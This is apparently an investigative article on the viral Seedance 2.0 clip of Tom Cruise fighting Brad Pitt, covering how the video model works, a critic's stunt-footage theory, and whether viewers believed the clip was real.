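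For 2.0 it describes a "unified" architecture that accepts text, images, video and audio. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* takes this to mean one system instead of two parallel streams. How that system works has not been published.

A single Seedance 2.0 generation can include background music, ambient sound and speech, and ByteDance reports that the model can choose effects or melodies to suit the scene. So Robinson didn't need to request music or add it afterwards to get the "haunting music" that The New York Times heard, probably in the First clip.

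The model can also write dialogue that the user didn't type. When ByteDance's raters judged how well version 1.5 followed story prompts, they allowed it to add missing visual details and dialogue, as long as the result kept to what the user intended. Seedance could therefore have written the exchange about Epstein in the Dialogue clip from a general request for an argument. But "our Russia operations" is oddly specific for a model to invent from such a request, and Robinson may well have typed it.

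### Where the unrequested detail comes from

A prompt that mentions no cuts can still produce an edited scene, because ByteDance trained the model on edited scenes. For version 1.0, software found the cuts in long videos and divided them into clips of at most 12 seconds. Some clips held a single shot, while others kept several shots that belonged together, such as a man swinging his fist and, after a cut, another man reeling. Each shot had its own caption, in the order of the action. The model could learn from these clips when cuts tend to come and what usually stays the same across them.

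In one of the Seedance 1.0 paper's examples, the user had to ask for the cuts. The prompt describes a woman in a red dress crying outside a bar, then a cut to the cigarette ends and empty bottles at her feet, then another cut as a man in a suit pats her on the shoulder. ByteDance reports that Seedance 2.0 can "autonomously plan shot sequencing". If that is accurate, Robinson could have got several camera angles without mentioning them in his prompt.

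The video model learned from long, detailed captions, written by a program, that covered actions, camera movements, appearance and visual style, but users type short prompts. In version 1.0, a language model that ByteDance built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rewrites the user's prompt in the style of those captions, and the video model works from the rewritten version.

ByteDance trained the rewriter on short prompts paired with detailed captions. The rewriter sometimes changed a prompt's meaning, so ByteDance trained it again on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. In an invented example, it might expand "two men fight on a roof" into this prompt for the video model: "Two men in dark jackets circle each other on cracked concrete at dusk. The taller man lunges with his right fist. The camera swings behind his shoulder as the other man ducks."

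No prompt-rewriting step is documented for 2.0, but one probably exists in some form. ByteDance tests whether the model can turn "a vague or brief prompt" into something coherent and engaging, although it gives no separate score for that test. Atlas Cloud also offers an optional web search with text-to-video. Search results are useful only if something adds them to the instructions, so that service presumably modifies the prompt before generation. But the video model might plan all the shots itself, and ByteDance's results don't show whether it does or whether a separate step helps. If 2.0 does rewrite prompts, Robinson's two lines could be everything he wrote and still only a small part of the text used to generate the First clip.

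People's preferences are another source of detail. After the main training of version 1.0, ByteDance trained the model further on a smaller set of good videos with hand-checked captions. People then compared generated videos and picked the best and worst. ByteDance used their choices to train three reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a video. One covers basic soundness and how well the video matches the text, another covers movement, and the third covers looks. ByteDance then adjusted the video model to raise the predicted ratings.

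This affects everything the user doesn't specify. If raters prefer low golden light to flat office lighting, the model will tend towards golden light unless the prompt asks for something else. The Ankler thought this fight looked like the climax of a thriller, and that look may owe as much to thousands of earlier choices by raters as to the words in the prompt. ByteDance tuned version 1.5 in a similar way, including its sound. For 2.0, the company mentions a study in which evaluators tried to tell the model's videos from real ones, and says it used the results to adjust the look.

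The choice of training footage also matters. ByteDance removed blurred, badly composed and excessively jittery clips before training version 1.0, which probably made it harder for that model to imitate a handheld camera. But *Seedance 2.0* lists a handheld effect as new, in shots that follow a character as a video game camera does. These details are relevant to Peterson's remark that generators are bad at shaky camera work.

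### A worked example

Robinson hasn't published his prompt, so this one is invented:

> Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight hand to hand on a ruined rooftop.
> Dusk, action film look, both wearing black.

| Feature | What the prompt fixes | What the model must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | Two named actors | Their apparent age, hair, stubble and expressions |
| Clothes | Black | Jackets or T-shirts, the fabric, the shoes |
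| Place | A damaged roof | The city behind it, the height, the rubble |
| Light | Dusk | Its direction and colour, any smoke or dust |
| Blows | An unarmed fight | Who strikes first, every punch and duck, whether anyone kicks, who wins |
| Cuts | At most a hint, in "action film look" | How many, when, and to which angle |
| Lenses and camera | Nothing | Wide or close, high or low, steady or shaking |
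| Sound | Nothing | Impacts, breathing, wind, music, speech |
| Ending | Nothing | A finishing blow, or a stop in mid-fight |

The prompt has 20 words, or about 110 characters. Cloudflare documents a rate of 24 frames per second, so the 15-second clip has 360 frames. That is 18 frames, or three-quarters of a second of film, for each word. In total, the model generates nearly a billion pixel values from the prompt.

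The task is easier than those ratios suggest. One frame is nearly the same as the next, which is why the video compresses so well. The choices in the right-hand column also depend on each other. A rooftop at dusk in an action film suggests a skyline, low light and hard punches, and a person who heard the two lines could picture a fight too. The text narrows the possibilities to scenes of a certain kind, and the random noise at the start helps determine which one the model generates.

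A short prompt gives the user less control over the video. ByteDance's prompt for its sword duel is about 113 words long, which would be roughly three frames per word in a video of the same length. It specifies details as small as one fighter's hat splitting when the two land. Someone using the invented prompt above can't control whether Pitt ducks.

### Limits on length, size and references

A single generation in Seedance 2.0 lasts from 4 to 15 seconds, and its native output is 480p or 720p. Users can supply up to nine images, three videos and three sound files as references. A reseller's instructions, *seedance 2 video*, require each reference video to last between 2 and 15 seconds and all of them together to last no more than 15, so three clips of equal length could be at most five seconds each.

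Other services set their own limits. Cloudflare limits videos to 12 seconds and prompts to 2,000 characters, and offers 1080p. A later copy of its page, Cloudflare's *seedance 2.0*, adds 4K. ByteDance's paper doesn't list 1080p or 4K as native, so they may come from enlarging a smaller video or from a later update. A sharp, high-resolution copy of the First clip wouldn't prove that it wasn't made with Seedance, since anyone can enlarge a video.

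### A famous face from a name

A model can learn a person's face much as it learns what a golden retriever looks like. If the training material contains many images of Tom Cruise alongside text that names him, the name becomes linked to the features those images share. Films, trailers and interviews show him from every side and in all kinds of light, so the model can produce him at an angle that no single photograph shows, without needing to look up a picture and paste it in. A name that rarely appears in the training material would produce a generic face.

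All of this depends on the text containing names. The captions for version 1.0 describe people's appearance, but ByteDance doesn't say whether they identify anyone. Prompt expansion couldn't fill the gap, because a rewriter might add that Cruise has dark hair and a strong jaw, but that description fits many men. To generate two recognisable actors from their typed names, the video model must have learned to connect those names with their faces.

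Some evidence suggests that 2.0 learned particular identities. ByteDance reports that in video editing it gives more accurate results than its rivals for "well-known IP references". IP (intellectual property) here usually means famous characters and franchises, so the remark may not cover actors. Pan Tianhong's experience in February is better evidence, because a model that could supply his voice from a photograph had probably already connected his face with his voice. Far more footage exists of Cruise and Pitt than of Pan, so a model that had learned Pan's voice had probably learned their faces too. This does not show that their names alone would be enough to produce their likenesses.

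Little is known about the training data. *Seedance 1.0* describes it as legally and ethically sourced from "diverse public and licensed repositories", but doesn't name any of them. "Public" may only mean that anyone could watch the material, not that its owners agreed to its use. ByteDance also cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles, so at least some of the footage had already been released by a broadcaster, studio or other publisher. The paper lists classic Hong Kong cinema and retro Hollywood among the styles that version 1.0 can imitate. These details make it likely that version 1.0 trained on some film footage, but they don't identify any films, including any starring Cruise or Pitt. ByteDance has published nothing comparable about the data for 2.0.

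### Test results and admitted weaknesses

In ByteDance's text-to-video tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 out of 5 for movement. The next best model, Kling 3.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 3.10. Seedance also led on looks, sound and following the prompt, though following the prompt was its lowest average, at 3.43. About 67% of its videos scored at least 4 for movement, compared with 51% for following the prompt. A two-line fight prompt suits this model because it requires good movement and contains few instructions to get wrong.

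English speech was a strong point, with 4.17 for quality and 4.17 for matching the picture, which is relevant to the Dialogue clip.

The result closest to Robinson's subject is for "combat visual effects", where Seedance 2.0 scored 3.63 for movement and Kling 3.0 scored 2.25. The gap is large, but ByteDance started these videos from an image as well as text. Nearly every score in the category is also a multiple of one eighth, which suggests each model made only eight videos, so one or two unusually good ones could noticeably change the average.

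ByteDance designed these tests. A more independent comparison comes from Arena, a website where people see two videos from unnamed models and vote for the better one. On April 8, 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1,450 points, 79 ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. By the standard formula for such ratings, that lead means people would prefer its video to Veo's about 61% of the time. The score was based on 2,702 votes, and Arena marked it as preliminary. The ranking is now out of date. *ProxyGenBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests Seedance 2.0 alongside newer models such as Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5.

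These results probably apply to the model that was available when Robinson posted. The model identifier in ByteDance's April paper ends in 260128, which looks like the date January 28, 2026.

However, average scores are a poor guide to what a person will post. *ProxyGenBench* keeps one video per model for each task, while someone posting on X can run a prompt many times and keep the best result. In ByteDance's text-to-video test, about 10.4% of Seedance 2.0's videos got full marks for movement. If every attempt independently had that chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one such video 89% of the time. Attempts at the same prompt aren't fully independent, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, a model wouldn't have to be exceptional to produce one exceptional 15-second clip over many attempts. Robinson could also have got a good fight on his first try, since two-thirds of the videos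 scored 4 or more for movement.

ByteDance wrote in its February 12, 2026 announcement that Seedance 2.0 still needed more stable details, greater realism and livelier movement. It also mentioned occasional distorted sound, trouble keeping several people consistent, and errors in written text. The April paper adds slight deformations, implausible movement in unusual cases, visual noise, and lip-sync errors when more than one person speaks. Slight deformations would fit No Film School's complaint that the faces or bodies sometimes look wrong. The lip-sync problem is a risk for the Dialogue clip, where two men shout at each other.

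Among the tasks that use reference material, Seedance 2.0 did worst at extending existing videos. It scored 1.93 out of 3 for carrying out the task, against 2.78 for Veo 3.1, even though Veo could extend only videos it had generated itself. This weakness would affect anyone trying to extend a rooftop fight beyond 15 seconds, towards the five minutes that No Film School asked for.

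## Was footage of stuntmen used as input?

On February 18, 2026, Aron Peterson, the software developer who doubted the First clip's camera work and punches, published his case on his website, Shokunin Studio. He suspected a "bog standard video to video workflow", in which someone gives the model pictures of Cruise and Pitt and a filmed fight to copy. He also posted a side-by-side comparison on YouTube. Several entertainment sites picked up the story, with headlines that expressed much more certainty than he had.

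### Peterson's argument

Redmond (2026), in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, an article for the site Pajiba, quotes the blog post at length. Peterson relied on four observations:

1. AI video generators are bad at realistic camera movement, especially handheld shake, yet the First clip has it.
2. The two men pull their punches, which performers do to avoid hurting each other and a computer has no reason to do.
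3. Seedance's website shows two stuntmen performing the same choreography in front of a green screen.
4. The site uses that footage as input for another demonstration, an anime-style fight, so the tool can evidently take its moves from film.

He concluded that a crew had filmed stuntmen from several angles, that "a clip had to be generated for every angle", and that someone had then joined the clips for marketing.

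Peterson conceded that Seedance 2.0 was newer and more reliable than other generators, but he thought it very unlikely that "just two prompts and thirty seconds" could produce a fight with several camera angles. Robinson had mentioned one two-line prompt and had not said how long the clip took to make, so Peterson was partly objecting to a claim Robinson never made.

### The shaking camera

Peterson was probably right about the models he had seen before. *Seedance 2.0* reports movement scores out of 5 from ByteDance's text-to-video tests. On prompts for advanced camera work, the score rose from 2.31 for Seedance 1.5 to 3.77 for Seedance 2.0. It rose from 2.08 to 3.92 on prompts for special camera shots, and from 2.43 to 4.21 on prompts that tested editing rhythm. The model worked only from text in these tests, so a lively camera and quick cutting are no longer good evidence of real footage.

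The tests have no separate score for handheld shake, so they don't show how well Seedance 2.0 produces it. ByteDance mentions its new handheld effect when discussing videos that start from a picture. In the tests of such videos, Seedance 2.0 scored only 2.71 for movement on advanced camera work, and ByteDance admits that every model has room to improve there. Convincing shake from two lines of text would therefore still be a little surprising, though much less so than Peterson assumed.

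He was also suspicious because other Seedance demos "had the usual errors" and this one didn't. But people shared the first clip widely because it looked better than the rest. The most popular video of the week should have fewer errors than a handful of ordinary ones, however Robinson made it.

### The missed punches

Peterson argued that in a purely AI-generated video, a hit "should always be a very clearly visible hit". That would be reasonable if the model calculated where the fist and jaw were and what happened when they met, but a video model learns from its training footage what usually happens next. A model trained on film fights could learn to show a head snapping back without contact, because that footage rarely shows contact.

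Video generators also make punches miss by mistake. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.46 for movement on text-only prompts about physical feedback, which presumably means how things react when acted on. This was one of its lower results, and the score fell to 2.87 when the video started from a picture. A fist that stops short of a jaw could be a stuntman pulling the punch, a pattern the model learned from films, or an error, and there is no obvious way to tell which from the First clip.

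The visible misses may count slightly against a professional shoot, since a stunt crew would normally have hidden them. Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial arts film *Shang-Chi*, thought the fight was terrible and said that "anyone who has ever watched a martial arts movie" would know it. His post appears in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*. But two stuntmen filming a quick software demonstration might not do their best work, and a model that changed the camera angle could expose a gap they had hidden.

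### The green-screen footage

The green-screen footage is the only thing Peterson noticed that may not be compatible with a text prompt alone. If the fight in it matches the fight in the clip at length and in detail, that match would need an explanation.

The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI con-job* is the only one of the three main articles on Peterson's post that mentions looking for the footage. Its writer couldn't find it. The page had "inspiration" examples, mostly AI-generated women and children, and every "see more" link led to an error. The writer wondered whether the reference videos were behind a paywall. Peterson said the search had taken him ten seconds. Both accounts could be true, since websites change, especially around a launch.

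It isn't clear whose website this was. ByteDance's research team has an official page for the model, and the company offered the model to users through its own services, including Jimeng. The page that The A.V. Club describes sounds more like a gallery of users' work, or a reseller using the model's name, than a research team's page, though that is only a guess from a few sentences. If a reseller hosted the footage, that would be weak evidence about what ByteDance did. And if any user could download the footage as a sample, Robinson could have used it without the company's help.

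#### Is the match exact?

Peterson wrote that the stuntmen perform "the same fight choreography". The A.V. Club could not find the original but found his side-by-side video persuasive. Kotaku also mentions the comparison but doesn't describe which parts match.

None of this shows that the two videos match exactly. The three articles don't report whether the cuts fall at the same moments, whether the camera follows the same path, or whether Peterson ran both videos at their original speed. An editor can make two similar fights look identical by trimming one and slowing the other until the punches line up. There is no sign that Peterson did this, but anyone checking his work would need to rule it out.

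A rough calculation shows why the closeness of the match matters. Suppose a fight has eight moves and a fighter could plausibly make any of six at each point. Two independent fights would then match throughout about once in 1.7 million tries (6 to the power of 8). But screen fights are full of clichés, and if convention leaves only two likely choices at each point, the odds shorten to 1 in 256. If the timing of each blow and the position of the camera matched as well, coincidence would be very hard to believe, but a loose resemblance between two men trading punches would prove almost nothing.

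Robinson could still have used footage of stuntmen even if the fight in his clip only loosely matches it. In ByteDance's test of how closely models follow the movement in a reference video, Seedance 2.0 averaged 2.64 out of 5, and its rivals all scored below 2. Footage of stuntmen would therefore often produce a fight that resembled theirs without copying every move.

The model scored higher when it edited an existing video, with 3.79 for following the supplied material and 3.75 for leaving the rest unchanged. So if the clip matched footage of the stuntmen exactly in moves, framing and cuts, that would suggest an edit or a face replacement more than a new video guided by their movements.

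#### Which video came first?

Even an exact match would not show which video was made from the other. Peterson took the green-screen footage to be the source, but *Seedance 2.0* describes a model that can replace both the people and the setting in a video. Someone could have given it the First clip and asked for two men in front of a green screen. At most eight days passed between Robinson's post and Peterson's, which is enough time to do this. It would be an odd request, and real stuntmen are the simpler explanation. An upload date before February 10 would rule out the possibility that the green-screen footage was generated from the First clip. The performers could also rule it out by confirming that they had fought this fight, but the articles don't name them.

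The model may also have been trained on the footage. Shangbao (2026), a newspaper in the Philippines, reports that Pan Tianhong's photograph also led the model to generate a building resembling his company's office. Pan took this as near proof that ByteDance had trained the model on his company's videos. If the stunt footage was in the training data, the model could generate a similar fight from a text prompt alone. But a model can learn the look of a much-filmed building far more easily than fifteen seconds of moves in the right order, so training is an unlikely explanation for an exact match.

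### What the anime demonstration proves

Peterson was right that Seedance 2.0 can do what he described. ByteDance's tests include combining the movement from a video with a person's appearance from a picture. They also include replacing the person in a video with one from a picture, which the company says matches "real workflows". Using the second method with a video of a stuntman and a photograph of Tom Cruise would be very close to what Peterson theorized.

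ByteDance now sells this openly. *Turn Green Screen Clips into Film Scenes*, a page for Dreamina, one of its video services, promises to preserve "actor movements, timing, interactions, and staging" while generating a new world around the performers. The page's Q&A says this works for two actors in physical contact. Another Dreamina page, *Seedance 2.5 Green Screen Reference AI Video Generator*, offers to "guide exact motion" with a green-screen clip. Both pages concern Seedance 2.5, so they don't show how well 2.0 did this in February.

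But ByteDance also advertises the other method. Dreamina's *Create Viral Fight Scenes with Seedance AI Fight Video Generator* promises realistic battles with Seedance 2.0 "from simple prompts". Since the company advertises both methods, its marketing doesn't show which one Robinson used.

Peterson didn't offer enough evidence for his conclusion about separate angles, because Seedance 2.0 can generate a single video that includes cuts. If the stunt footage already contained the cuts, one generation could have followed the whole sequence, and if it didn't, the model could have added some. An older generator that produced one continuous shot at a time would have required a clip for every angle.

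### Five explanations

Some of the possible explanations are compatible. For example, Robinson could have used both stunt footage and pictures of faces, or joined several videos that were each generated from text alone.

| Explanation | What would confirm it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | The service's record of the generation, with no files attached | Robinson's caption and his joke about typing two lines |
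| Text and pictures of the actors | A record that lists the pictures | Two recognisable faces, which typed names might also produce |
| Text and stunt footage | Footage older than the First clip that matches it move for move | Peterson's comparison |
| Several generations edited together | Several records, or an editing project | Multiple angles, which one generation can also produce |
| A demonstration supplied by ByteDance | A copy older than Robinson's post, or messages between them | One unsupported phrase from No Film School |

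Robinson could settle most of this with a screen recording of his account history, if he still has it. ByteDance presumably could too.

The soundtrack might help show, without anyone's cooperation, whether Robinson joined several videos. If he did, and kept the sound that came with each, the music or background noise should change abruptly at some of the cuts. Sound that continues smoothly through every cut would suggest either one generation or a soundtrack added afterwards. No published analysis of the First clip reports such a check.

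Robinson's variations could also help, since The Express Tribune reported that their core choreography stayed the same. Someone could line up the Dialogue clip with the green-screen footage, as Peterson did with the First clip. If both clips follow the stuntmen closely but differ from each other in small ways, the footage is probably their common source. If the Dialogue clip follows the First clip more closely than it follows the stuntmen, Robinson may have fed the First clip back into the model.

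#### The block on real people

ByteDance's February 9 restrictions seem to cover stunt footage as well as photographs. TechNode quotes Jimeng's operators as banning "real-human-like" photos, which could cover a realistic AI picture of Cruise. Shangbao quotes the staff message to creators as referring to "real-person materials", which seems to include film of two stuntmen. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) cites early users and mentions only photos.

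If the block covered video and worked, Robinson had only about two days to upload a filmed fight through the public service, which makes both explanations that rely on uploads slightly less likely. The block would not have affected a demonstration made inside ByteDance, and it might not have affected sample footage that the service provided.

#### Did ByteDance supply it?

No Film School wrote, without giving a source, that the clip "originated from a Chinese company" and that Robinson then tweeted it. A few lines later, the writer explains that the actors can't easily sue because the company is Chinese, so he or she may have meant only that a Chinese company made the tool. No Film School also calls the fight fully generated and denies that anyone pasted faces onto stuntmen, which contradicts half of Peterson's theory.

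Robinson didn't say in his caption who typed the prompt, but he later joked about typing it himself. If ByteDance gave him the video, that joke was a lie, or at least very misleading.

Nobody has produced evidence of contact between Robinson and ByteDance. The company did promote the model with demo videos that The Decoder, an AI news site, thought were "almost certainly cherry-picked", but it released those under its own name. Secretly giving a director a video of two Hollywood stars would have been strange marketing when the company was rushing to block real people's faces in those same days. Pulliam-Moore lists the Motion Picture Association, Disney, Paramount and Netflix among those who sent cease-and-desist letters. Still, companies do misjudge marketing, and he thought the whole rollout felt like "a viral stunt".

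### What the headlines added

Peterson acknowledged that he hadn't tested Seedance 2.0 himself. He wrote that the evidence "appears to show" the use of stuntmen, but also wrote, "Only Seedance knows".

Redmond's headline calls the video a sham, and his article states as fact that Seedance "faked the results to build up hype". The A.V. Club was more careful in places, writing "may be another AI grift", but also told readers that the video "appears to be made by humans". Kotaku wrote "probably still snake oil" and ended by quoting the television writer David Slack, who said "it was a con".

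The four accounts agree, but they all rely on Peterson's blog post. The A.V. Club found the post through Slack, and Kotaku quotes Slack's summary of it. Redmond called the comparison "damning". None of them reports finding the footage independently, asking ByteDance about it, or running a prompt.

The headlines would go too far even if Peterson were right. If Robinson did upload footage of two stuntmen, his caption would have left out the most important ingredient, and people would have good reason to feel misled about how little work the clip took. But Seedance would still have generated two convincing likenesses, a ruined rooftop and perhaps the sound, so "made by humans" would describe little more than the moves. The difference would matter a lot to fight choreographers, who would still have a job, and less to the people who build or light sets.

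### Fights that other people have generated

The best way to test the claim that text alone couldn't produce the First clip is to see what text prompts alone have produced since. No published test combines a short prompt, no uploads, two recognisable actors, a fistfight and a stated number of attempts, but several come close on one or two of these points.

In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who often tries out new AI tools, gave Seedance 2.0 the prompt "a mech battle between Neanderthal and Homo Sapiens" (a mech is a giant piloted robot). gentic.news' *Seedance 2.0 Generates Complex 'Mech Battle' Video from Text Prompt* (2026) reports that the result was a coherent battle, with weapons firing amid explosions in the snow. Mollick joked that this was "exactly what happened, historically". The article is AI-generated and names the wrong company as Seedance's developer, so it is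 a poor source for anything beyond the prompt and his reaction.

The prompt is eight words long, far shorter than two lines. There is presumably no stunt footage of Neanderthals in robots, so the model must have generated the battle without it. But unrealistic movement is harder to notice in a giant robot than in a man, because viewers know how a punched man staggers.

ByteDance's sword duel is a closer comparison because it shows two people fighting and was generated from text alone, but the prompt was long and the company chose which result to publish. In ByteDance's tests of text-only prompts, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.79 for movement in "same-type interaction", which presumably includes two people acting on each other, while Seedance 1.5 scored 2.29. For intense sports motion, they scored 3.79 and 2.00. These scores are averages over a set of prompts, so they are better evidence than a single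 duel, even though ByteDance designed the test.

Atlas Cloud's *Multi-Shot Fight Scene Generated with Only 3 Reference Images and Simple Prompt* shows two women in a martial arts fight on a city street at night. The 77-word prompt specifies a wide shot, tracking shots, close-ups of impacts and footwork, and a low camera that circles the fighters, but no individual punches or kicks. Because the references were three still images, the movement between poses had to come from the model. This is direct evidence that a multi-angle human fight doesn't need filmed stunts. However, it doesn't show what the model can do from text alone, and Atlas Cloud sells access to the model, so it had an incentive to show its best result.

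Wallstreetcn's reviewer also began with a still, a photograph of martial artists fighting. The reviewer had found that characters' features drifted in earlier tools whenever a prompt called for several shots, so users had to keep retrying, and judged Seedance 2.0 more stable. The design platform Kittl ran about 200 prompts between February and May 2026 and rated Seedance 2.0 the strongest model in its lineup for choreography, action and natural human movement. Kittl's rating supports the general claim about movement but doesn't document individual fights.

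TechRadar's *I’ve been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don’t have to* (2026) describes social media flooded with fight videos by late February, including at least two rematches between Neo and Agent Smith from *The Matrix*, and a fight between Doctor Strange and Superman. The writer, Lance Ulanoff, noticed a "fixation on hand-to-hand combat". It is very unlikely that everyone who made these videos had stuntmen to film. But many of them could have used film clips as references, and few people posting such videos say what they uploaded.

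Ulanoff suspected that creators who claimed a "single prompt" were being "somewhat disingenuous", so he asked one, Christopher Gwinn, how he had made a short comedy in the style of the 1960s. Gwinn created one starting image with Google's image model Nano Banana, used it for the whole sequence, and made more images from screenshots of some videos. Seedance wrote most of the dialogue from his descriptions of each scene. He sometimes adjusted the lines and reran the prompt, and he finally cut everything together in ordinary editing software.

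Gwinn's method doesn't fit neatly with either side of the argument about Robinson, because Gwinn used far more than a prompt but, as far as he described it, no filmed performance. If skilled users typically worked this way in February, anything Robinson's caption left out was probably a starting picture, several attempts or some editing, rather than footage of stuntmen. But Gwinn was making a comedy several shots long, and a 15-second joke needs less preparation.

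### Trying to repeat it

Anyone who types two lines about Cruise and Pitt into Seedance 2.0 now faces obstacles that Robinson may not have faced. After complaints from Hollywood, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against the unauthorised use of people's likenesses. On February 24, Pulliam-Moore wrote that ByteDance had not yet released a version that stopped users from generating material it had no rights to. A text-only test with the actors' names might therefore still have been informative for about two weeks after the First clip. None of the articles that called the video fake reports running such a test.

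The safeguards came later. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reported in mid-March that engineers were adding protections against further intellectual property violations. By July, Adobe's version rejected any reference image or video in which it detected a real human face, though users could still describe a face in the prompt.

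Under these rules, a test of Peterson's theory through Adobe would fail at the upload, because the software would reject the stuntmen's faces as well as photographs of the stars. Filming the fight from behind, or with the performers in masks, might get past the check but would change the test. A text-only attempt could start, but an error or a clip of two generic men might mean either that the model had never learned the actors' names or that a filter had removed them. Even an exact copy of the model from February would give misleading results with a new filter in front of it.

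A success would be easier to interpret. If a two-line prompt with no uploads produced a comparable fight between the two stars, Peterson's main objection would fail, although Robinson might still have made his clip another way.

Anyone could still test the part of the question that doesn't depend on famous faces. They could give Seedance 2.0 a two-line prompt for two men in black fighting on a ruined roof, with nothing attached, and run it 100 times. At outside providers' prices, 100 videos of 15 seconds would cost $450. Posting all of them would show how often text alone produces several angles, a shaking camera and punches that miss.

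## Did viewers take the clip for real film footage?

Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt never had this fight, whatever material Robinson gave the model. Several news outlets wrote as if much of the public had believed the fight was real. Others wrote that nobody could have told the clip was AI without a label, or that people knew it was AI and thought it was as good as a studio film. Coverage often conflates these claims, although they need different evidence.

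Almost every reported reaction to Robinson's videos is admiration, alarm or scorn from someone who already knew that AI was involved. Such reactions can show that people admired the videos, but not that they took them for real footage. If someone had asked when the new Cruise and Pitt film was coming out, that would show that at least one person believed the scene. Testing whether people could tell without a label would require showing them the video without one.

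### Claims that people were fooled

IBTimes UK made the boldest claim, calling the fight "convincing enough to fool half the internet". It then reported 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours and said the facial expressions "held up even on a second watch". Even if each view came from a different person who believed the scene was real, that would be only about 0.02% of the roughly six billion people who use the internet. The phrase is a figure of speech, but it is the closest thing to an estimate in the coverage.

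In the English version of Trabucchi's article in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the headline says the duel "fooled us all", but the text calls the video "blatantly fake". The English is a machine translation, so the Italian may be milder. The article names nobody who was deceived.

Two outlets presented the use of AI as a surprise, but their wording isn't evidence that any viewers were surprised. Inside Edition told its audience on February 16, "Turns out, it was all AI-generated," although Robinson had named the tool in his caption six days earlier. Far Out's *The role Brad Pitt couldn't wait to be over* opens by saying that readers "might think" they have recently seen Pitt hitting Cruise in a new blockbuster, "but of course" they haven't.

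Some writers made the more careful claim that the video would have passed for real footage without a label. RTÉ's writer thought a cinema audience who saw the Dialogue clip among the trailers might be forgiven for thinking it was legitimate. That is plausible, since people expect trailers to be for real films. Nick Schager, a Daily Beast critic quoted in The Week, called the fight "virtually indistinguishable from reality". But both writers already knew the video was AI-generated, so they couldn't tell by introspection whether they would have guessed.

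The National's columnist says that for several months they had been able to identify AI videos only by their implausible content, and no longer by their picture quality. The columnist also asserts that people with less screen time are "often fooled completely", but gives no figure or example.

There is no known count of the people who believed Robinson's videos were real, and no viewer survey, fact-check or named person who thought the actors had filmed the fight has come to light. This is only weak evidence that everyone knew the videos were AI-generated, because journalists were mostly writing about Hollywood's fears and few people admit to being fooled. If one in a hundred of the first 3 million views of the Dialogue clip came from someone who believed it, that would be up to 30,000 people, and quite possibly none of them would have appeared in a newspaper.

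### What people could read beside the video

In his caption, Robinson called the First clip "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2", which was a clear enough label for people who follow AI. But the caption, which Kotaku quotes in full, doesn't include the term "AI", and Seedance 2.0 had been publicly available for only three or four days. Anyone who hadn't heard of it had to work out what Robinson meant from the word "prompt" and the joke about Hollywood being "cooked".

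The Dialogue clip was labelled even less clearly, with a caption that mentions neither AI nor Seedance. RTÉ refers to "a simple disclaimer that it was made using AI", but the post it embeds has no such wording. The writer was probably thinking of the caption on the First clip. The Dialogue clip was the more popular of the two, and a newcomer could more easily have watched it without learning how Robinson made it.

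The Dialogue clip is harder to mistake for real film footage. Someone could have taken the argument about Epstein for a scene from a very strange satire, but most people would at least have wondered where it came from.

The copies that journalists reproduced kept the label or made it clearer. Two of them gave viewers better information than Robinson's own followers had. The combat-sports site Calfkicker embedded a February 11 post in which an X user described the fight as "created using Seedance 2.0" and called its details "too real". Proto Thema describes a version circulating under the title "Tom Cruise vs Brad Pitt: AI-Generated Smackdown".

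Unlabelled copies very likely existed too. No Film School's writer mentioned that people had been texting each other the video. A texted link leads to Robinson's caption, but a saved file comes with no explanation unless the sender adds one. Sending the file would have been the easiest way to mislead somebody, deliberately or not, and the hardest for a reporter to trace.

Viewers could also use what they knew about the actors. Cruise and Pitt have made only one film together, *Interview with the Vampire* in 1994, according to Proto Thema. A second would have been big news, so film fans who hadn't heard of one had good reason to doubt the clip. Casual viewers had less reason, and a new film together would not have seemed absurd, since the two men are still on good terms. Stenzel's article in Entertainment Weekly includes a photograph of them at the London premiere of *F1*.

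### Rhett Reese's reaction

Journalists most often quoted the reaction of Rhett Reese, the *Deadpool* screenwriter. He shared the First clip with the words "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." According to The Week, his post made the video go viral.

Reese seems to have quoted Robinson's post instead of uploading a copy of the clip. In Proto Thema's reproduction, Reese's text ends in an ordinary shortened link, whereas posts with an uploaded video end in a link to the media. If he did quote the post, people who saw his remark on X would normally have seen Robinson's caption just below it.

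Reese's later posts show that he hadn't mistaken the clip for real footage, although his remark alone could be read that way. In one post, which Deseret News reproduced, he predicted that "in next to no time" one person at a computer would be able to make a film indistinguishable from Hollywood's. He wrote that the film would be "tremendous" if that person had Christopher Nolan's talent and taste, and he expected somebody like that to come along soon.

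Reese then clarified that he was "terrified" of AI moving into creative work, not at all excited about it. He wrote that many people he loved faced losing careers they loved, and that he was at risk himself. He said he had not meant "It's over" to sound "cavalier or flippant". The video had blown him away because it was so professional, which he wrote was "exactly why I'm scared". Stenzel also quotes his reply to people who disagreed, in which he wrote that anyone who truly thought the video was "unimpressive slop" had nothing to worry about, but that he was "shook".

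In an interview that The New York Times published on February 16, Reese said the video had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine. He could see people losing jobs "all over the place" because of the technology, and said an AI screenplay would be cheaper than one of his. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would make AI go away, at least in creative fields.

Reese's fear makes sense only because he knew that AI had generated the fight. A real film of Cruise and Pitt fighting would have meant work for people like him. He used the word "indistinguishable" for whole films that he expects people to make in future. His posts are good evidence of how professional the First clip looked to someone who writes action films for a living, but they don't show that it deceived anyone.

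The same goes for most of the ordinary viewers in news reports. *Brad Pitt & Tom Cruise AI Fight Video Goes Viral*, in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, says X users were shocked at how realistic the "AI-generated visuals" looked. Many replied that "Hollywood is cooked", and several called the app "phenomenal". The article is about the video in which the men argue about Epstein. Robinson's caption on that video didn't mention AI, but these users knew it was involved. They may have learned this from the replies, news reports or his earlier post.

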